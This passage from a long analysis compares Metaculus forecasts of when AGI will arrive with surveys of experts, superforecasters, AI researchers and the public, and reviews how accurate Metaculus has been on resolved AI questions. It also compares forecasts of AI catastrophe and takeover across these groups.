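Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within about a year and covered every subject on the site. Dillon left out longer horizons because an earlier analysis had found Metaculus poorly calibrated on them. None of the studies measures *ρ* for the date of AGI.

Forecasters' errors could easily be more correlated on AGI than on a question like next month's inflation. Inflation forecasters get fresh data and soon learn whether their method works, while AGI forecasters may rely on the same few arguments for a decade without any result to correct them. But people also disagree more deeply about AGI, including about what would count as AGI, so some of their errors may cancel out.

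Estimating how strongly forecasters' errors are correlated requires the same people's forecasts on many resolved AI questions, preferably made several years ahead. Metaculus keeps individual forecasts, so the data could come from its records. The AGI question alone won't be enough, even after it resolves, because it will have only one outcome. If AGI arrives eight years later than the crowd predicted, nobody will be able to tell from that question alone whether the forecasters shared a bad assumption or a war interrupted the supply of chips.

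Researchers could start by comparing how far apart forecasts were with how far they were from the truth. *Experts' earning forecasts* did this for financial analysts who predict company profits, and found that their typical error was about ten times the spread between their forecasts for large American companies and about seven times for European ones. The paper attributes the gap to analysts copying each other. A similar gap on resolved AI questions would show that forecasters had been wrong in the same direction, though an event that nobody could have foreseen would also produce one.

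Asking people recruited elsewhere the same AI questions at the same time would help to separate the two explanations. Both crowds would miss an unforeseeable event, whereas a bias peculiar to Metaculus would affect only its own forecasters. But if both crowds had picked up the same bias from newspapers or language models, their errors would still look like bad luck.

The effect of seeing the Community Prediction is easier to test, because Metaculus controls who sees it. Metaculus could hide it from a random half of the forecasters on a set of new AI questions until the questions close, and ask everyone what they had read and which models they had consulted. If the half who couldn't see it disagreed more with each other but had a more accurate median, copying would be making the crowd's forecast less accurate. If their median was no more accurate, showing the prediction would be doing little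 harm to accuracy.

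## How the AI forecasts compare with those of experts and other groups

Forecasts from people recruited elsewhere are a useful check on Metaculus forecasts, as long as both groups predicted roughly the same event at roughly the same time.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers and economists, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The institute chooses the experts, whereas Metaculus users sign themselves up.

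The eighth wave of the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists forecast whether, and when, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

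The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. At least 200 or so experts must have taken part, since 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this wave and the first one.

The year 2050 isn't comparable with a Metaculus date, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 80% puts that chance back:

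- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

By this estimate, the experts don't give AGI a 50% chance until the late 2050s. The figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate answers, but they are far lower than the Metaculus forecasts. In early December 2026, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance of a first general AI system before 15 April 2030. A few months earlier, it had given a 75% chance of one before October 2036, whereas the LEAP experts gave about 20% by 2039.

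### What the definitions explain

The Metaculus question requires a single system to answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, assemble a model car and pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. The model car makes the question harder than LEAP's, which doesn't require a robot. But it is easier in another way, because a system could pass all the Metaculus tests and still not count as AGI for LEAP if it was worse than a good tax lawyer or too expensive to replace one.

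LEAP's date also depends on what the panelists will say. If sceptics on the panel take five years to concede that AGI exists, the date could be five years later even though the technology arrived at the same time.

These differences would explain the whole gap only if Metaculus forecasters expected more than 25 years to pass between a system that meets their criteria and one that most LEAP panelists would accept. That is unlikely, because forecasters on a separate Metaculus question expect only 28 months between the first weakly general AI and superintelligence, which would presumably outperform the tax lawyer too. Those 357 forecasters may not be typical of the 1,900 on the general AI question, but most of the gap still looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

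The timing of the surveys explains a little more of the gap. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter, the Metaculus date for general AI was July 2033 early in the year, so it had moved more than three years earlier by December. LEAP's panelists answered between those two points and might give earlier dates now. But even July 2033 is more than twenty years before the late 2050s.

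LEAP's panelists had already raised their expectations by the eighth wave. In both the first wave and the eighth, they forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The experts and superforecasters have therefore been moving in the same direction as Metaculus, but they started from much more cautious forecasts.

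### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It contacts everyone it can reach who has published in leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on the December 2024 survey and summarizes the new timing forecasts as "sooner than we thought".

The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents. The project asked some of them when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, had put the 50% date at 2060. The researchers' date therefore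 moved 13 years earlier between surveys about a year apart, a far larger change than in the Metaculus date during 2026.

"Every task" is a very demanding standard that includes physical work, so the 2047 date would probably be later than a Metaculus date even if the same people had given both. The survey shows how much the wording matters. Other respondents, chosen at random, forecast when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, even though the two should arrive at about the same time, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every job.

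That difference is more than twice the gap between Metaculus and the LEAP experts, and it arose within a single survey, between randomly assigned groups. The claim that "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" therefore depends heavily on the question's wording, though this doesn't show that wording also explains the gap with Metaculus. Someone could quote 2047 to make researchers sound close to Metaculus, or 2116 to make them sound sceptical.

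The published year also depends on statistical choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a full curve to each person's three points and combine the curves. Suppose three researchers give a 10%, a 20% and a 90% chance of AGI by a given year. Their mean is 40% and their median is 20%, so an analyst who uses means will report an earlier date than one who uses medians.

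### Which experts

A survey of everyone who publishes on AI may miss large differences between kinds of AI researcher. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large this divide is across the whole field.

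In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, 91% of its staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and more than half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). A date of April 2030 for general AI would not seem unusual at that company. If "experts" means the staff of a leading AI company, the Metaculus crowd may resemble them fairly well, though people with high expectations of AI are probably more likely to choose to work there.

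LEAP's experts come from several fields and disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Many individual LEAP experts may therefore be closer to Metaculus than to their panel's median. The vast majority of the experts' forecasts were still far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

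### Who doesn't answer

Expert surveys have selection problems of their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people for its 2023 survey, and only about 15% answered. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey.

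At least one prominent researcher declined to take part because of his opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, as he explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

The response figures alone can't rule out a serious bias. Half of the respondents gave a chance of 5% or more that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, but they make up only 7.5% of everyone contacted. The share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the people who didn't answer agreed with them, to 92.5%, if all of them did.

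Grace answers this criticism in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the project paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in it. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%.

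These checks make it unlikely that the 5% figure is due to worried researchers answering in large numbers. They do less to rule out an effect from sceptics who, like Dietterich, did not take part. A tiny informal poll suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. Even if all of them would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall only from 50% to about 46%.

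Some of the survey's known biases would make the researchers' timelines too long. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents did. Without this bias, the survey's timelines would be slightly closer to those on Metaculus.

### Superforecasters before 2026

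Superforecasters' forecasts haven't always been so close to those of experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and forecast long-term risks over four months, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. The tournament rewarded participants for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

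One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered it.

| Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% |

In the earlier survey, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2050 less than half the probability that the experts did. By 2026, according to the LEAP figures, superforecasters gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, and experts gave about a 40% chance by 2050. If the two surveys are comparable, the superforecasters nearly doubled their forecast and the experts barely changed theirs. But the surveys questioned different people. They also used different judges of whether AGI had arrived. One relied on Bostrom and the other on a majority of a panel, which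 could decide years earlier or later than he would.

*Futures of Intelligence* cites another panel, whose 43 superforecasters were even more cautious. They gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070.

Superforecasters now seem to expect faster progress than experts on some questions and slower progress on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which both groups estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. But in LEAP's eighth wave, superforecasters expected AI to manage long software tasks sooner than experts did.

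Superforecasters' skill on geopolitical questions may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

### The public

LEAP also put its question about software tasks to the public, so three groups can be compared on the same event. The question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

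| Group | Median year | Longest tasks expected by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, but their dates for when AI would handle eight-hour tasks were up to nine years apart. They had the same definition and answered in the same three weeks, so the gap is a real difference in expectations. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that could already handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

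The LEAP public consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, so it isn't a random sample either. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but they may still follow the news more closely than other Americans.

Sacher and colleagues found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic staff. Only 5% of US workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by then. These are shares of people who hold a view, so they can't be compared with a probability on Metaculus. A group where everyone gives an event a 39% chance is very different from one where 39% of people are sure of it.

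There is no direct comparison of the public's AGI forecasts with those on Metaculus, but both can be compared with the LEAP experts' forecasts. The public expects slower progress than the experts, who expect AGI decades later than the Metaculus crowd does, so Metaculus is probably even further from the public than from the experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about AI's effects on the US economy. Adding Metaculus users as a sixth group in such a study would allow a direct comparison, without differences in wording and date.

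Until somebody does that, these are the closest pairs on timing:

| Group | Its forecast | Metaculus forecast | How much definitions explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | About 20% by 2039 | 75% by October 2036 | Probably a small part of the gap |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | About 40% by 2047 | 75% by October 2036 | Probably a small part of the gap |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2047 | 50% by April 2030 | Perhaps a large part, since "every task" is a higher bar; the survey is also three years older |

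### Forecasts of catastrophe

People who expect AGI soon don't necessarily expect it to be disastrous. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a broader catastrophe, in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

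| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario matches the Metaculus question better, because that question starts from the arrival of AGI. If the risk rises evenly between 2030 and 2050, the experts' forecasts imply about a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2035, five years after AI reaches that level. Extinction is only the worst form of such a catastrophe, so their chance of extinction must be lower, and could well be 1% or less.

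The LEAP experts and the Metaculus crowd are decades apart on when AGI will arrive, but they may hardly differ on how likely it is to kill everyone soon afterwards. If anything, Metaculus could be more pessimistic. The experts' 10% forecast for 2100 is higher than Metaculus's 1%, but it covers a much longer period and a much lower death toll.

The AI researchers' median of 5% is also higher than Metaculus's 1%, but the forecasts again cover different events. AI Impacts counts permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and allows a century or more. One version of its question produced a median of 10%. A researcher who expects people to survive under the control of machines would include that outcome in their AI Impacts forecast but not in their Metaculus forecast.

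LEAP also has forecasts of smaller harms from all three of its groups. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. But only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters seem to expect both more harm and more benefit from AI than the public does.

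### Samotsvety and the community's view of risk

A much larger gap on risk appeared in 2022 between Metaculus and Samotsvety, a small forecasting group that one might have expected to agree with it. Many of Samotsvety's members have ties to the rationalist or effective-altruist communities, and one member, the *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland, also forecasts on Metaculus. The group gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, would take over by 2100. A reader put the Metaculus figure at 2–2.5%, about a tenth of that.

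Samotsvety's 25% forecast is conditional on no other catastrophe happening before AI becomes capable enough to attempt a takeover. Removing this condition makes little difference. If an earlier catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and would make a takeover impossible, the forecast would fall to 22.5%. It would fall to 2.5% only if the chance of an earlier catastrophe were 90%.

The difference between an AI takeover and mass death could matter much more. AI could take control of the world and leave most people alive, in which case a Metaculus question that counts deaths would resolve No. If the reader's figure was for extinction, a one-in-ten chance that a takeover kills everybody would make the two forecasts agree exactly. People who think a takeover would very probably end in extinction can't reconcile the forecasts this way.

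The gap between the Metaculus and Samotsvety risk forecasts suggests that people outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities have considerable influence on the Metaculus forecast, or that people inside those communities disagree sharply about risk. Otherwise the two forecasts should have been close, since Samotsvety's forecasters are so well connected to these communities. Sharp disagreement is easy to believe, because Samotsvety is a handful of people who chose to work together and was never meant to be a sample of either community.

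Fewer than a tenth as many people have answered the extinction question as the AGI date question, so the communities could also have much more influence on one forecast than on the other.

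## What resolved AI questions show about accuracy and bias

Metaculus forecasters may differ from AI researchers, superforecasters and the public and still be right about AI. We can check this partly by looking at resolved questions about smaller milestones. If the crowd expects AGI around 2030 because it overestimates the pace of AI progress in general, it should also have expected AI to win competitions and break records sooner than AI actually did.

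### Why the first results come early

In 2021 Charles Dillon reviewed 259 Metaculus questions about AI. He used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime. Of the 41 questions about when something would happen, seven had resolved. Six of the seven events came before the crowd's median date, and five came so early that the crowd had given them less than a 25% chance of happening by then.

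This makes the crowd look too cautious, but events that come early are also the first to resolve. Suppose a crowd gives eight milestones the same median date, the end of 2030, and has no bias at all. Four milestones come before that date, in 2024, 2026, 2027 and 2029, and four come after it, in 2031, 2033, 2035 and 2038. What an analyst finds depends on when they look:

| Checked at the end of | Resolved | Came early | Share early |
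|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 2032 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2038 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

A check can avoid this problem by including the unresolved questions and comparing the number of events the crowd expected by that day with the number that happened. If the crowd had given each of the eight milestones a 3-in-8 chance of arriving by the end of 2027, it would have expected three, the number that arrived. If it had given each a 6-in-8 chance, it would have expected six, and its forecasts would have put the milestones too soon.

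Dillon did this for all 41 date questions:

| Chance the crowd gave of resolving by the time of the review | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Using the lowest probability in each band, the crowd expected 5.75 of the 11 events in the first three rows to happen (5 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25), but only four did. The last row is hard to judge because the crowd could have expected anywhere from almost none to seven of its 30 events to happen.

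After the correction, the crowd looks slightly over-eager rather than cautious, but the evidence is thin. Commenters thought that one of the unresolved questions in the top row should perhaps have resolved already, which would raise the number of events from four to five. Other questions were overdue. Their author told Dillon that up to 40 would be resolved within weeks, but 18 months later this hadn't happened.

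### The record up to 2023

Dillon found stronger signs that forecasters expected developments too soon in 41 questions about whether something would happen by a given date. All 41 ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the probabilities had been accurate and the questions unrelated, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been about 1 in 40.

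The early-resolution skew can't explain this result. A development can resolve a question Yes at any time, while a No usually has to wait for the deadline, so the skew would make AI progress look faster than expected. But the questions were related, since a slow few months in AI could delay many developments at once. The result is also much less surprising under the more cautious forecasts, since the lower-quartile forecasts on each question imply a 25% chance that 11 or fewer developments would happen.

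The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.203 (lower is better). Of the developments asked about, 27% happened on schedule. Someone who knew that rate in advance, but nothing about the individual questions, could have scored slightly better, at 0.196, by forecasting 27% every time.

Some forecasts failed even though the forecasters may have been right about what AI could do. In one case, a benchmark score didn't improve much, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. In another, researchers met the technical requirements but hadn't submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required.

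The forecasters had a different weakness on questions with a numerical answer, where they were far too sure of themselves in both directions. Of 16 such questions that bore on the speed or safety of AI progress, eight came out on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the other side. Only two answers fell within the middle half of the crowd's range, where eight should have. If the crowd had been well calibrated and the questions unrelated, the chance of two or fewer would have been about 1 in 480.

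In March 2023 another analyst reported that the Community Prediction did little better than chance on AI questions, with a Brier score of 0.237 against 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus replied by analyzing a larger set of 64 binary questions and 88 questions with a number or date as the answer. It scored the numeric and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats one forecast of a number as many yes-or-no forecasts (will the answer be at most 10, at most 11 and so on) and averages their Brier scores.

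| | Binary questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus argued that 0.207 is a respectable score for hard questions. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have done worse on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. The result for questions about numbers and dates is more convincing, because the chance of beating the baseline by luck was under 0.1%.

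The "knowing nothing" baseline is easy to beat, though, because it spreads probability evenly over the whole range. A forecaster can beat it just by noticing that benchmark scores tend to rise. A line drawn through past results would be harder to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that individual forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat simple trend extrapolation on 38 questions about AI, climate technology and other subjects. The Metaculus scores show that the crowd knew something about AI, but not whether its forecasts were better than trend extrapolation would have been.

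### Which kinds of progress the crowd misjudged

Dillon's even split on numerical questions could hide errors that cancel out. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for such errors in a tournament that offered prize money. Open Philanthropy, where Prieto worked, commissioned the tournament. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed and checked where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution. If the crowd is unbiased, outcomes should fall above its median about as often as below it.

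Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias. Within categories, there were clear ones:

| Subject | Forecasts compared with outcomes |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Number of research papers | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

Metaculus forecasts were too high on computing questions but too low on benchmarks, so the crowd was not simply too optimistic about AI. The overestimates are also weaker evidence about AI forecasting than they seem, because the computing questions included rankings of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and Prieto attributed the biggest misses to a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus really had underestimated benchmarks, but thought that forecasters had probably become bolder since.

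The forecasts were only modestly accurate. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the range, and their average log score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, called this comparison unfair because many of the tournament's questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known.

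Prieto also scored an earlier series, from late 2019 and early 2020, whose forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. If concern about AI made people expect progress too soon, that bias should have appeared in these forecasts. Prieto found no bias in either direction on the 34 questions that had resolved, though a small bias could easily go undetected with so few questions.

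### Metaculus against other groups

The most direct comparison with other forecasters concerns two tests for language models, MATH (contest problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares forecasts from the summer of 2022 for the best scores on 30 June 2023, including those of Steinhardt himself, a professor at Berkeley. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that test. Metaculus had forecast slightly more progress than he had, and he judged its forecasts to be slightly better.

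Forecasters on the rival platform Hypermind had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Steinhardt also ranked Metaculus above the experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. That part of the ranking was provisional because those groups had predicted scores for 2024, and the results were not yet available. He had to use Metaculus's updated forecast instead, which favours Metaculus.

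The real results later confirmed that both groups in the tournament had been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters outside Metaculus have mostly continued to underestimate AI progress. In October 2026 Todd compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, by a little. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher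 than most on the LEAP panel, but models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue and AI's progress in mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

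Todd's comparison shows that superforecasters and experts have recently expected slower AI progress than occurred, so their later AGI dates are a weaker reason to dismiss Metaculus's early ones. But it doesn't show that Metaculus did any better, which would require checking its own forecasts for the same period.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The few Metaculus forecasts that can be set against recent milestones missed in both directions:

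| Milestone | Metaculus median | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics | 28 November 2025 | 41 | 3 February 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 65.7% | 15 | 40.7% |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of 2025 | 94.2% | 10 | 80.9% |
| First weakly general AI system | 18 October 2025 | not given | Unresolved in July–October 2026 |

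The first row comes from qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) and shows the last median date forecast before the question resolved. The medal came almost ten months before that date. The question could have stayed open until 2079, so it has the same skew as Dillon's date questions.

The next two forecasts were too high by a wide margin. When 15 people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the middle half of their forecasts ran from 52% to 78.5%. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025) asked about a test of fixing real software problems. It came from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and took forecasts for only eight days in February. Forecasters may have overcorrected after earlier surprises, but 10 or 15 people are poor evidence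 about the 1,900 on the AGI question.

The median date in the last row has already passed. When a trader opened the prediction-market question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus crowd gave weakly general AI an even chance of arriving by 18 October 2025. By the listing from the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median had moved to September 2027. A single missed median proves little, because half of all events should come after their median forecast dates. The requirements may also be making the forecast date later. One trader bet against arrival by 2025 because a single unified system had to do everything, including play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

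Wording can also keep a question open after most people would say the milestone has passed. AI reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021) requires an open-source system. The question was still open months later, with a median forecast of August 2026. If an analyst counted it as a milestone the crowd had expected too soon, part of the measured error would reflect the choice between open and closed software.

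### Whether expecting AGI soon makes forecasts worse

A survey outside Metaculus tested the suspicion about eager forecasters more directly. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group, and the survey's organisers scored the answers. The 421 participants closely resembled the crowd that critics imagine on Metaculus. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

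Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good. They predicted 40% for FrontierMath, which was almost exactly right, and 88% for SWE-bench Verified, which was seven points too high. Their forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of everyday computer use and 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

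Epoch AI also compared participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks, so their long-run views affected their short-range forecasts, but hardly affected their accuracy. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.01, compared with +0.06 for the others. Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

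If the same holds on Metaculus, having many forecasters who expect AGI soon wouldn't necessarily make its short-range AI forecasts less accurate. But one year is a weak test. Fast progress in 2025 favoured the people who expected it, yet they did no better than the rest, and in a slow year they might have done much worse.

### How far the short-range record reaches

Most of these results concern events within a year or two. An analyst in March 2023 calculated the Community Prediction's Brier score at different times before questions resolved, with the number of questions in brackets:

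| Time before resolution | All subjects | AI |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | none |

The crowd's AI forecasts made a year ahead were slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Each row of the table covers a different set of questions, so it doesn't show exactly how fast accuracy falls over longer time ranges. Only eight questions across all subjects could be scored five years ahead, and none was about AI.

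The number of resolved questions with a five-year-old forecast is almost certainly well above eight by now, because questions opened as late as November 2021 can have one in December 2026, whereas in March 2023 they had to date from before March 2018, when Metaculus was little more than two years old. The number of such AI questions is probably still small, since only one AI question had even a three-year-old forecast in 2023, and the analyses published since then mostly cover shorter horizons.

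Even an excellent record of forecasting benchmarks wouldn't settle when AGI will arrive, because people who agree about benchmarks can disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly on how much progress on benchmarks counts as progress towards AGI. If the Metaculus crowd shares Lifland's view and Erdil is right, it could forecast every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about the arrival of AGI by decades.

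The arrival of AGI will be only one result to judge the crowd's forecast by, and the forecast range is so wide that both 2029 and 2035 would fit well within it. Arrival in the 2050s would be strong evidence against the forecast, but few people would still need the forecast by then.

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder still to check, because nobody would be left to resolve the question if humanity died out, and survival would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and another gives 10%. Survival is 99% likely on the first forecast and 90% likely on the second, so it would favour the first by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would then give the first a 52% chance of being right and the second 48%.

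The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions of its 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate, so these results don't help identify whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, which is also the Metaculus crowd's median date for the first general AI system.

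## The dispute over what the AI numbers represent

The AGI questions won't be scored for years, so people who quote the Metaculus dates have to judge them by who made them and how. Some think the dates mostly repeat what one community already believed. Others object only to calling them expert opinion, and still others think the forecasters do too little work. Defenders regard the dates as useful informed opinion.

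### A community's worldview

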